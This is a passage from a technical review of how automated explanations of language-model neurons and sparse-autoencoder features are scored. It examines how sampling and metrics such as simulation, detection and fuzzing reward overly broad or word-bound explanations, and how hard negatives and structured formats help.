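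Scoring explanations on 25 activating and 25 random snippets from the "stop" corpus usually favors the broad explanation, "the word 'stop'". There is an 80% chance that the random snippets include no inactive "stop", in which case the broad explanation's correlation is exactly 1, while the narrow one typically gets about 0.65. Over the whole corpus, the broad explanation scored 0.31 and the narrow one 0.77, so the sampling reverses their ranking. With only five random snippets, as in the 2023 method, the chance of a perfect score for the broad explanation rises to 96%.

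EleutherAI made the same criticism in 2024, noting that a scorer could mark "stop" in every context and still reach a high correlation. This criticism also helps explain why an audit by Huang and colleagues found high error rates even among the explanations with the best simulation scores. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the mismatch between scores and error rates to top-and-random sampling.

Using a different formula, such as F1, on the same sample would not help. On the detection test's 100 activating and 100 random snippets, F1 is about 0.996 for "the word 'stop'" and 0.75 for "'stop' after 'don't'". F1 penalizes breadth only if the sample includes, in their true proportion, snippets that match the broad explanation but don't activate the feature, or if the calculation corrects for their absence.

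The standard correction weights each input by p/q, where p is its probability under uniform sampling and q its probability under the sampling actually used. In the detection test, each activating snippet then counts once and each random negative counts 999 times. This removes the bias but leaves the estimate very noisy. The broad explanation's estimated precision is 1 if the sample contains no inactive "stop", but only 0.09 if it contains one.

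A better sample concentrates on inputs that matter to the result. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, a follow-up on image models, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a lightweight image-and-text model to guess where a concept appears. They then favoured inputs for which both this guess and the activation were far from average, and corrected with p/q. This sampling needed about 30 times fewer human labels than uniform sampling for the same error. *Beyond Top Activations*, the final version of the paper, reports a saving of about 40 times when this sampling is used with a better way of combining raters' answers. Sampling by activation alone, with the correction, also beat uniform sampling, though by less.

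For the explanation "the word 'stop'", a text search could provide the quick guess. A sample of 100 snippets from the 1,000 that contain the word would give an estimated precision of about 0.1, give or take 0.03. Many of the sampled snippets would be hard negatives, which some language-model pipelines now include.

Scorer errors set another limit. Human raters in the follow-up were wrong 13% of the time, and when a concept is rare, even a much lower error rate can produce more false acceptances than true ones. If a scorer wrongly accepted 1% of the snippets that do not fit an explanation, the correct explanation would get 999 false acceptances and 100 true ones over the whole "stop" corpus. Its precision would appear to be 0.09, slightly below that of "the word 'stop'", while its balanced accuracy would still be 0.995. The insensitivity that hides broad explanations also protects the detection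 score from scorer errors, which makes that score hard to replace with F1 on a uniform sample.

### From metrics to language-model scores

Oikarinen and colleagues did not test detection, fuzzing or any other score that uses a language model as the judge. Their missing-labels and extra-labels tests used only true labels, and their comparison over ten settings used either true labels or the guesses of an image-and-text model. The statistics behind the scores are documented, but the claim that the scores inherit their weaknesses is in most cases an inference.

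| Score | Statistic | Likely to miss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Correlation on a top-and-random sample | Breadth | Tested with true labels |
| Detection | Balanced accuracy | Breadth | Inferred from the statistic |
| Fuzzing | Balanced accuracy on marked tokens | Breadth | Inferred from the statistic |
| Embedding and surprisal | AUC | Breadth | Inferred from the statistic |
| Generation, as a difference in mean response | Close to mean activation difference | Narrowness | A close variant tested with true labels |
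| Generation, as a share of activating texts | Precision on written texts | Narrowness | Inferred from the statistic |
| Clarity in FADE | Rescaled inverse AUC | Narrowness | Inferred from the statistic |

Paulo and colleagues introduced the embedding and surprisal scores as options that need less compute. The embedding score compares a numerical summary of the explanation with summaries of the texts. The surprisal score measures whether the explanation makes activating texts easier for a model to predict.

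Neuronpedia's formula for fuzzing is balanced accuracy, and the marked tokens in non-activating contexts are random. A random token is hardly ever "stop", so fuzzing should give the two explanations about the same scores as detection does, 0.995 and 0.80. This assumes the scorer judges by the explanation and not by other cues in the snippets.

Generation scores favour narrow explanations partly because of how researchers choose the comparison texts. They usually label every text the model wrote from the explanation as positive and all ordinary text as negative. Some ordinary text also fits the explanation, so the concept vector is missing some positive labels. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, a metric that ignores missing labels is a sensible choice for such data, but it cannot penalise an explanation for leaving things out.

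Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) divide the scores in much the same way in *Semantic Regexes*, by reasoning about them directly. They expect slightly narrow explanations to do well on clarity, and slightly broad ones to do well on detection, fuzzing and FADE's two other activation scores, responsiveness and purity.

Responsiveness may not belong in that group because, like inverse AUC, it compares activations on texts with and without the concept. Calculated on the whole "stop" corpus, with ties counted as half, it would be 0.10 for the broad explanation and 1.00 for the narrow one. On equal numbers of activating and random non-activating snippets, it would be 0.99 for the broad explanation and 0.71 for the narrow one. The direction of its bias therefore depends on the sample, and Boggust and colleagues' expectation holds for samples with many activating texts.

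Agreement between scores is weak evidence against a bias that they share. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores, but all three penalise broad explanations too little. Agreement with human ratings may be weak evidence too. Paulo and colleagues report rank correlations with human ratings of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but their raters judged how well an explanation matched a given text. "The word 'stop'" matches "I can't stop thinking about it" even if that explanation is too broad for the feature.

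Scores with opposite weaknesses are more useful together. Oikarinen and colleagues combined several pairs of metrics using harmonic means and found that a pair usually passes both tests if one metric punishes breadth and the other narrowness. Recall with AUC fails because neither punishes breadth. The closest match to detection plus generation is balanced accuracy with precision. With this pair, the broad explanation in the "stop" example scores 0.18, the narrow one 0.89 and the correct one 1. The pair passed both tests on ideal neurons at every frequency, but it registered missing labels for only 64% of a set of hidden neurons in an image model.

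## Why do explanations name words when the feature tracks an idea?

Better scores help a team choose among explanations only if the explainer has written a good one, and often it just names a word. In a typical case, Delphi described a feature as "The phrase 'so far'", though the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date". The layout of the prompt makes this error likely. Naming the word is also a sensible default, because many features respond to particular words. On those features, explainers sometimes make the opposite mistake and describe a theme that the feature doesn't track.

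### What the explainer sees

Paulo and colleagues call the marked tokens "special words" in Delphi's prompt, and nothing draws attention to the rest of the text. In a longer version of the prompt, the explainer first lists a few of the marked words and looks for a pattern in them, then considers the surrounding text, and then forms a hypothesis. If all the marked tokens are the same word, the first step already gives an answer that fits every snippet. The extra reasoning steps took more compute without clearly raising the scores.

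Neuronpedia's version of the 2023 method gives the explainer even less evidence. According to Boggust and colleagues, the explainer gets the five snippets that activate the feature most strongly and completes the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". Those five may all express an idea in the same words. If 80% of a feature's activations are on "so far" and the rest are on phrases with the same meaning, five activating snippets drawn at random would all contain "so far" about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The top five will all contain it even more often if "so far" also activates the feature more strongly than the other phrases do.

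Of 40 snippets shown to the explainer, about eight would contain the other phrases. The explainer could still leave these out, since Delphi's instructions ask for a short answer and allow it to ignore uninformative examples. The omission would have little effect on the score. A scorer given only "the phrase 'so far'" would recognise 80% of the activating snippets and reject nearly all the non-activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.9. The better explanation, "phrases meaning 'up to now'", could add at most 0.1, and less if the scorer also accepted phrases such as "until today" that don't activate the feature.

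An explanation can also name a recurring word that the feature doesn't track. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit, Delphi attributed a feature for television-related nouns to the preposition "on". A plausible reason is that the nouns vary between snippets, while "on" keeps appearing before them.

### When the word is the right answer

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a public set of GPT-2 Small SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. Even in layer 8, two thirds of the way through the model, 76% of the features activated on some token with no text before it.

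They trace this to how SAEs are trained. An SAE learns to copy the model's vectors accurately, and the vector at a token usually resembles the one that token would have without context. Some short word sequences are more than a million times as common as others. An SAE can therefore reduce its average error most by devoting features to common words and phrases. Word-like features may be more common in larger SAEs, where each feature tends to respond to fewer tokens.

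Dooms and Wilhelm also ran the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens through the model. A minority of the layer 8 features responded to none of them, and these had more interesting meanings. An explainer that always named a word or short phrase would do fairly well on most features of this SAE but fail on that minority, which probably includes many of those researchers most want to understand.

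By a stricter definition, single-word features are rare. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at the 20 tokens that activate each feature most strongly. A feature passed if one whole word, in any of its forms, made up at least 60% of those tokens and the second-highest activation was at least 30% below the highest. Only 364 of the 294,912 features in the GPT-2 Small SAEs passed, and 91% of those were in the first layer. Counting word fragments too raised the number to 4,227. These figures differ from Dooms and Wilhelm's mostly because of the definitions, since a feature can respond to several common words without any one of them dominating.

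### How much can a list of words predict?

A token-lookup table measures how far a feature depends on the current token alone. For each token t in the vocabulary, the table stores the feature's average activation:

L(t) = average of a over all occurrences of t

To predict the activation at a token, one looks up the token and ignores the rest of the text. No other prediction based only on the current token can have a higher correlation with the true activations, which comes to

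r = √(Var(L) / Var(a))

over the corpus that supplied the averages. In the invented "stop" corpus, the feature is active on a tenth of all occurrences of "stop". The table predicts 0.1 at each of them and 0 everywhere else, and its correlation is √0.1, or about 0.32. An explanation that scores higher must say something about the context. One that scores no higher might as well be a list of words.

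Top-and-random sampling would spoil this test too, since the lookup table would also get close to 1.

Bills and colleagues used token baselines in their 2023 work on GPT-2 XL. According to their contribution notes, Dan Mossing found many of the less trivial neurons by comparing neurons with these baselines. They included neurons for similes, which no single word identifies. Atkinson and Feucht add that the team also had GPT-4 write explanations from only the top entries of the token lookup table, with no surrounding text. They also report that ordinary explanations scored lower in deeper layers.

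A lookup table ignores even the previous word. Neuron to Graph, a method that Gao and colleagues improved and applied to SAE features, produces lists of short token sequences without using a language model as the explainer. It starts from up to 16 randomly chosen activating texts. For each text, it:

1. finds the shortest ending that still activates the feature;
2. replaces each token in that ending with a padding token, and records a wildcard wherever the feature stays active;
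3. adds a padding token at the start, to check whether the position in the text matters.

For the "stop" feature, the method should produce "don't stop", "can't stop" and "won't stop", which is exactly right. But it cannot express "any phrase meaning 'up to now'", so it can only list phrases found in its examples. One feature that Gao and colleagues show has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so its list was accurate but incomplete. For another feature, both figures were about 0.05. Gao and colleagues say the method captures only very simple patterns.

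Neither baseline can distinguish a list from a category. If a feature is active on every colour word, a lookup table predicts it almost perfectly. But "colour words" is a better explanation than a list of twelve colours, because it also covers colours missing from the list. Separating the two requires testing words that the explainer hasn't seen.

### Right tokens, wrong contexts

Paulo and colleagues noticed that an explanation can identify the right tokens but not the contexts in which they are active. Such an explanation can score high on fuzzing but lower on detection, especially if the tokens are common.

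Suppose a feature tracks cooking instructions but is active only on the word "the" in recipes. Every mark in the snippets is on "the", so the explainer writes "the word 'the'". If 5% of all tokens are "the", about 80% of ordinary 32-token snippets contain it. In the detection test, the scorer accepts all the activating snippets but also about 80% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is only 0.60. In the fuzzing test, the wrong marks are on random tokens, and only 5% of those are "the". The scorer rejects the other 95%, so its balanced accuracy is 0.975.

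The next table compares this with two other explanations, assuming that the scorer makes no mistakes, each wrongly marked snippet has one marked token, and 1% of ordinary snippets come from recipes. In the last column, hard negatives that contain the same word as the activating snippets replace the random non-activating snippets.

| Explanation | Fuzzing, wrong marks in activating snippets | Fuzzing, wrong marks in other snippets | Detection, random negatives | Detection, hard negatives |
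|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'the'", for the recipe feature | 1.00 | 0.975 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "recipes", for the recipe feature | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "the word 'stop'", for the "stop" feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.50 |

A fuzzing score well above the detection score suggests that the explanation names the right tokens but leaves out the context. The reverse gap suggests that it describes the right kind of text but doesn't identify which token is active. This second pattern appears only when the wrong marks are in activating snippets.

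The absence of a gap proves much less. Like "the word 'the'", the explanation "the word 'stop'" leaves out the context, but both its scores are nearly perfect because "stop" is rare. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives cannot show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in a particular setting. This can be tested with hard negatives, which lower the detection score for "the word 'stop'" to 0.50. Missing synonyms don't produce a gap either. "The phrase 'so far'" fails on the same 20% of activating snippets in both tests, so both scores are about 0.9.

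Paulo and colleagues give an example from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B in which an explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The explanation began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The feature was active on "is needed" in a sentence about the software Magento, and on "is" in a remark about technically correct syntax. When these words were marked, the scorer accepted them. Without the marks, it rejected both sentences and accepted others in which the feature was inactive, such as one about something that "is better in the long run". Most English sentences contain linking verbs, so the explanation gave the scorer almost no information about which sentences activated the feature.

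Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation between fuzzing and detection scores was 0.73, so the two rarely disagree by much. Simulation scores correlated at 0.75 with fuzzing but only 0.44 with detection. A project that reports simulation and fuzzing together is therefore measuring much the same thing twice, and detection would add more information.

A high fuzzing score doesn't always mean the explanation identifies the exact tokens. Another feature's explanation in the same layer, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the scorer to tell marked links from marked text that wasn't a link. Simulation required it to identify which parts of a web address activate the feature, and the explanation didn't cover that.

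### Explanations more abstract than the feature

Some instructions in Delphi's prompt discourage the explainer from naming single words. They tell it to summarise patterns instead of giving examples of important tokens. One worked example shows three snippets with the marked idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment", which adds a claim about mood based on only those three snippets. These instructions help when a feature tracks an idea, but they encourage the explainer to invent a theme when it doesn't.

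One of Paulo and colleagues' features has an explanation that begins "Prevalence of logical operators and conjunctions in text", but the active token in all three sentences they quote is "plus". One sentence mentions the cost of a unit "plus installation and construction costs". The word "and" also fits the explanation, but the scorer correctly predicted activation only on "plus". The simulation score was 0.73, so the scorer apparently inferred details that weren't in the explanation.

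Other explanations name the right word and then add an interpretation. Boggust and colleagues found a feature that responds to the number 54. Its explanation mentioned the sequence "54" but also described years, times and numeric references associated with events. Another explanation said that the phrase "expected to" often indicates anticipation or prediction. When a participant in their user study was asked for a phrase that would *not* activate the feature, they relied on this explanation and wrote a sentence about someone who didn't know the meaning of the phrase "expected to". The feature activated strongly because it responds to the words even when the sentence doesn't express anticipation.

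Spelling can mislead in the same way. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, ask whether automatic explanations hide how activations depend on context. The example in their title suggests a feature that responds to spelling as well as meaning, since "coffee" and "coffins" share their first four letters but little meaning.

Cho and colleagues' data give a rough upper limit on how often this error occurs for the simplest features. Neuronpedia's explanation contained the word itself for 64% of features dominated by a single word, compared with 8% of other features. Explanations for the remaining 36% of single-word features left the word out, though some may still be adequate, for example if they use a synonym. Under a stricter definition of a single-word feature, 19% still left it out. These features come from GPT-2 Small and are mostly in its first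 layer, where an abstract theme is least likely to be correct.

### Supposed reasoning features

The error matters most when the theme is something researchers hope to find, such as reasoning. The "therefore" test mentioned earlier comes from a study that checked features other methods would identify as reasoning features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers compared each feature's activations on written-out reasoning, such as solutions to hard mathematics problems, with its activations on ordinary text. They kept the 100 features with the largest difference relative to the spread of the activations.

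They then took the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text without any reasoning. If a feature's top tokens were "so" and "wait", they would add those words to text such as a product review. They tried several ways of placing the tokens and classified each feature by the strongest effect.

Depending on the combination, the inserted tokens significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. This range includes weak effects, and in the main experiments 23% to 66% of features were in the most strongly token-driven category. The results also varied within one model family. For layer 27 of Gemma 3 4B, tested with mathematics solutions, only 11 of the 100 features did not respond to the tokens alone. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the number was 55.

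Features that passed this test went on to a second one, in which Gemini 3 Pro searched for counterexamples. The model received a feature's top tokens and several reasoning texts with the activation at each token, and proposed what the feature might really be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of text:

- Text with the proposed pattern but no reasoning. This counted as a false positive if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning texts.
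- Paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. These counted as false negatives if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

The search stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three counterexamples of each kind. Gemini 3 Pro then used the evidence to classify the feature. It classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to the formal style of a textbook problem.

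The second test is very strict. A feature that tracked reasoning in 95% of texts could still fail, because a search that targets its weak points needs to find only a few exceptions. The result is weak evidence of how often these features are wrong on ordinary text. It also doesn't show whether the model represents reasoning through many features at once. The injection results are harder to dismiss, because adding a few words to unrelated text activated many of the features.

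The team selected features by their activations and did not test machine-written explanations. But the snippets that activate such a feature most strongly would all be careful arguments, so "logical reasoning" would fit everything in an explainer's input if it received only those snippets. Showing that this explanation is wrong requires text that has either the cue words or the reasoning, but not both.

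*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs could detect backtracking, where a writer drops one plan and tries another, after the typical cue words were removed. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is backtracking without a typical cue, whereas "Please wait by the entrance" contains the cue "wait" but no backtracking. Two kinds of ordinary SAE found fewer than 5% of the backtracking passages, while an SAE trained on the average vector of a whole stretch of text found 66%. Both used the same layer of the same model, so the model carries information about backtracking that doesn't depend on the cue words. The ordinary SAEs failed to isolate that information, and an explainer can't find an idea in a feature that doesn't track it.

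Wang and colleagues also estimated how many features track something beyond surface patterns. They drew 1,000 features at random from an ordinary SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and examined ten strong snippets for each, all from different documents. A feature passed if at least six of the ten shared a stable meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain. Only 17.2% passed, compared with 34.8% for the SAE trained on averages. The 82.8% that failed include features with no clear pattern as well as word features.

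Dooms and Wilhelm changed the SAE in a different way. They added a table with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, so that

x̂ = W_dec z + b + W_lookup(t)

where t is the current token. Since the table already supplies what is typical of the token, the features can specialise in what the context adds. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one common type of SAE. That is a small sample, as they point out, but the difference is in the expected direction. Both results suggest that some of what looks like an explainer's lexical bias is an accurate description of lexical features.

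### Separating words from meanings

Ordinary English often leaves it unclear how abstract an explanation is meant to be. "Color" could refer to the string of letters, to the word in all its forms, or to red, blue and green. Boggust and colleagues developed semantic regexes, a small formal language in which the explainer has to choose:

| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" |
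| Lexeme | All forms of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Words or phrases from an area of meaning | "red", "blue" |
| Context | Any of the above, but only in a certain setting | A colour word in politics, as in "Green Party" but not "green apple" |

Components can follow one another, be alternatives or be optional. The "stop" feature would be the symbol "don't", "can't" or "won't" followed by the symbol "stop". The "so far" feature would be a field of phrases meaning "up to now". The team surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added components until they could describe every feature they examined.

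GPT-4o mini wrote and scored explanations in this language and in ordinary English, for 100 features per layer from three SAEs. Boggust and colleagues conclude that the two are about equally accurate. Their statistical tests support this most strongly for clarity, the generation score from FADE, where semantic regexes were at most 5% worse on all three SAEs. For detection, the tests confirmed that limit on only one SAE. Semantic regexes were also much shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 139 for Delphi-style explanations, which leaves less room for invented themes.

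In the user study, 24 AI experts read an explanation and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. On 9 of the 12 features, they separated the phrases from the near miss at least as well with semantic regexes. But an explainer can still choose the wrong level with semantic regexes. For a feature that responds to the names of famous musicians, GPT-4o mini chose the field "musician", which wrongly implies that "guitarist" would activate it.

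Since each component has a definite level of abstraction, Boggust and colleagues could measure how the levels change through a model. They generated explanations for 1,000 features in every layer. In later layers, explanations had more components on average, and fewer had only one. Lexemes became less common and fields more common. This fits Cho and colleagues' finding that single-word features are concentrated in the first layer of GPT-2 Small.

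However, these counts describe the explanations rather than the features themselves, and GPT-4o mini wrote each explanation from the ten snippets that activated the feature most strongly. The counts will understate how abstract the later layers are if these explanations tend to name words when a feature tracks an idea, and overstate it if they tend to invent themes.

The study of reasoning features calculated, without using an explainer, how much of each Gemma 3 4B feature's total activation fell on its 30 most activating tokens. This share was lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones, so dependence on particular words does not simply decline with depth. Late layers increasingly prepare the next token, which may make their features depend on particular words again. In this model at least, explanations that only name a word are most doubtful in the middle layers, while abstract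 explanations need the most checking in the early and late layers.

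## Why do vague explanations score well?

An explanation can score highly even when it covers more text than the feature responds to, either because it names a word without its context or because it adds a theme the feature doesn't track. The first known case is the "don't stop" neuron that Bills and colleagues found in 2023. Its explanation covered every "stop" and still got a high score.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues used this case to warn of an "illusion" of interpretability. People who look through a feature's activating snippets often recognise a pattern quickly, and a broad explanation seems right because it fits every snippet. Gao and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as SAEs grow, because larger SAEs have rarer and more specific features. This was hard to check because measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator took a very large amount of computation.

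The same mistake appeared in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, which compared several prompts on puzzles with known answers. The answer to one puzzle was language about something being stopped, prevented or halted, but only when negated. With the original 2023 prompt, GPT-4 answered "verbs related to cessation or stopping", which scored 0 out of 3. With one of the alternative prompts, it answered that the sentences were negative and used the verb "stop", which scored 3 out of 3. GPT-4 could therefore describe both conditions, but whether it did depended on the prompt. In another puzzle, the answer was years that are historically inaccurate, and GPT-4's explanation under the original prompt left out the inaccuracy.

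Newer explanations have the same fault. He et al. describe an SAE feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The existing explanation was about third-person singular verbs, but texts written from it did not activate the feature. Because "Hates" is such a verb, the explanation fits the activating snippets, but it also fits a large part of English text.

### Three hundred high-scoring explanations

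Huang and colleagues ran the first large test of whether high-scoring explanations are correct. They drew 300 explanations at random from the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8. If the score were reliable, these would be among the best in the whole set.

The team tested each explanation for precision and recall. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each one, then checked whether the neuron was active on those words. For the explanation "color-related words", the sentences mentioned shades such as violet and magenta. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for token sequences on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each sequence fit the explanation. The team checked the material by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences valid.

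Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. The neuron was inactive on about a third of the words that fit its explanation, and the explanation missed half of what did activate it. The explanations were still informative, because explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00.

Within this group, a higher simulation score did not mean a better explanation, as the correlation between the score and F1 was −0.1. But all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range is weak evidence about the full range. An explanation that scores 0.9 may well be better than one that scores 0.2, but it is probably not better than one that scores 0.8.

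The precision figure is more reliable than the recall figure. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, which helps precision because even a faint response to "magenta" counts as a success, but hurts recall because the explanation has to account for every faint response. OpenAI had claimed only that explanations with such scores cover most of a neuron's strongest activations, so some of the activations they missed fall outside that claim.

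On the other hand, the precision was measured on a list of 20 equally weighted examples, which ignores how often each one occurs in ordinary text. If a neuron responds to "red" and "blue" but not to "magenta" or "violet", the precision will be higher on real text, where "red" and "blue" are more common. The researchers also removed ambiguous sentences from the test sets, which was reasonable but excluded some of the cases in which an explanation's vagueness would have mattered.

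Recall was lower than precision for these neurons, so overly broad explanations cannot be the only problem, or even the larger one. Most of the missed activations were on text that was unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of its own, as one would expect from neurons with several meanings. The team also inspected 100 explanations with missed activations and found that at least six had missed antonyms. One neuron, explained as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to big or major ones. That explanation was too narrow, and "changes described by their size" would have been better.

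SAE features are supposed to have fewer separate meanings than neurons. If they do, fewer errors should come from missing a second meaning, and overly broad explanations should account for a larger share of the errors that remain. This is a guess, because nobody appears to have repeated the audit in the same form on SAE features.

Where Huang and colleagues did find explanations that were too broad, the cause was often the same as in the "don't stop" case. The neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on weekdays only after the preposition "on", where it was also active on "Google" and "Facebook". Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others, probably because topics lack the clear boundaries of spelling rules.

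### What five random snippets can reveal

Huang and colleagues also explained why the simulation score missed these errors. They imagined a neuron that is active only on "2000" and an explanation that covers "2000" and "2001". If a test contains both years equally often, the explanation has a precision of 0.5.

Of the ten snippets behind each score, the top five all contain "2000", so the explanation predicts them well. The error can only show if at least one of the five random snippets contains "2001". If a share p of all snippets does, the probability of that is

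1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

The approximation holds because p is small. If one snippet in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%, and the explanation can get a perfect score in the other 99.5% of draws.

The same calculation supports Gao and colleagues' prediction that the problem is worse for rarer features. If an explanation fits every activating text and has a precision of 0.5, false positives are as common as activations, so they become rarer as the feature does. The table gives the chance that a sample of non-activating snippets contains at least one false positive, and the sample size needed to raise that chance to 95%.

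| Snippets that activate the feature | Chance with 5 random negatives | Chance with 100 random negatives | Negatives needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 64% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% | 30,000 |

A reliable estimate of precision would take many false positives per feature, and so even larger samples.

At the rates EleutherAI measured, testing 3,000 negatives for a single feature would take more than 14 million tokens with simulation and about 435,000 with detection. Even detection is too expensive at that rate for a dictionary of a million features.

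The ten-snippet sample also hides activations that an explanation misses. If a neuron responds more weakly to a second meaning, the top five snippets may contain no examples of it, and the five random ones will very rarely contain any. This explains how explanations with a recall of 0.50 could have scores above 0.8. The sample also makes a moderate score easy to reach. Chen found that merely predicting activity on the first five sequences in OpenAI's files gives a correlation of 0.227.

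### Vague wording

Some explanations are broad in an easily recognised way, such as "the word 'stop'", but others have no clear boundary. Huang and colleagues report that more than 30% of the explanations in the 2023 dataset contain the phrase "related to". One, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could mean all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Another common form is a general concept followed by a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks.

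Vague wording lets the scorer stretch an explanation to cover activating snippets, and random negatives seldom penalise this. Suppose the pizza neuron is also active on "lasagne". The scorer can accept a snippet about lasagne as a related food item. This loose reading is unlikely to cause errors on the random negatives, which will mostly be about topics like tax law or football that nobody would count as food. A snippet about sushi would be harder, because the scorer would have to decide whether sushi counts as "related", but random negatives hardly ever include one.

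Instructions can discourage vague wording. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to filter features and their existing explanations, and instructs it to be conservative about words like "things", "terms" and "important words" and not to reward explanations that describe only the topic of the whole sentence. Such a filter can catch "important words in descriptions", but not "third-person singular verbs", which is far too broad even though it sounds precise.

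EleutherAI observed that explainer models tended to fix on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations when they were told to reason step by step or given more information about a feature. It thought the size of the models, which were from 2024, might be partly responsible.

### Choosing negatives that resemble the activating texts

A few hard negatives can test an explanation as well as thousands of random ones, but they are difficult to find without already knowing what the explanation gets wrong.

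EleutherAI took negatives for the detection test from text that activates similar features. Each SAE feature has a decoder direction, the vector that the SAE adds to its copy of the model's activations when the feature is active. Features with nearly parallel decoder directions represent similar concepts. Larger SAEs often split a concept among several such features, so the nearest neighbours of a "don't stop" feature might include one for "stop" as a command. For each feature, the team found the ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and used the ten snippets that activated each neighbour most strongly as negatives.

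Balanced accuracy fell from more than 80% to about chance, and rose again when the team used more distant features. The explanations identified a general area of meaning but barely helped the scorer tell a feature from the features closest to it.

A second approach is to collect sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, as Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) did in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They report that testing on these sentences exposes biases in existing methods, which tend to produce explanations that are too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. McCann groups the work with critiques of precision and credits it with formalising the bias towards recall in detection scores.

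Ma and colleagues also gave explanations a structured format made up of components, and used a tree-based method to refine them over several rounds. Both changes improved explanation quality. Components suit a feature with two meanings, because a single phrase that covers both is likely to cover much else too. A feature active on both riverbanks and mortgages would need a single phrase like "places and money", but two components could each stay narrow. *NeuronScope* (2026) applies a similar idea to neurons. It breaks a neuron's activations into small units of meaning, groups them, and refines an explanation of each group by checking it against the neuron's activations.

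The two kinds of hard negative probably catch different errors. A sentence similar in meaning to "the neighbours don't stop arguing", such as "the couple upstairs fight every night", would expose the explanation "complaints about noise at home", but not "the word 'stop'", because it does not contain that word. Catching the second explanation requires sentences that use "stop" in other settings, which a neighbouring feature or a simple text search is more likely to supply.

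A language model can also write the negative examples. Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, ran them through GPT-2, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation based on the activations. The revised explanations got higher simulation scores, but simulation scoring hardly penalises broad explanations, so the increase does not prove that the revisions made them more precise. EleutherAI did not try model-written counterexamples for scoring and expected difficulties, because models were not good at writing text that *almost* contains a concept.

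### Can a negative be too hard?

EleutherAI cautioned that the scorer's errors did not fully explain the fall to chance level. Similar features are often active on the same text, and the team had not removed such cases. Some of the "negatives" therefore activated the feature under test, and a scorer that correctly accepted them lost points.

It is possible to estimate how much this matters. Let t be the share of activating snippets the scorer accepts, f the share of truly inactive neighbour snippets it accepts, and q the share of supposed negatives that actually activate the feature. If the scorer treats these mislabelled snippets like other activating ones, its balanced accuracy is

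1/2 + (1 − q)(t − f)/2

Mislabelling multiplies the scorer's advantage over guessing by 1 − q, where q is the fraction of negatives that are mislabelled. With no mislabelled snippets and a balanced accuracy of 0.80, the advantage is 0.30. If half the negatives were mislabelled, the advantage would be 0.15 and the balanced accuracy 0.65. Mislabelling alone could bring balanced accuracy down to 0.5 only if almost all the negatives activated the feature. More likely, the explanations failed to separate the neighbours, and the overlap made the failure look worse.

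A researcher can easily remove the mislabelled snippets by running each candidate through the model and keeping only those on which the feature stays inactive. It is harder to deal with inactive texts that do fit the correct concept. In an SAE that keeps only the k largest activations at each token, a feature can be inactive on a fitting text just because k other features were stronger. The same thing happens in incoherent splitting, where one concept is divided arbitrarily between two features. If an explainer described both features as "colour words", each explanation would fail on snippets that activate the other feature, but there may be no better English description. The low score would then be due to a fault in the SAE rather than the explainer.

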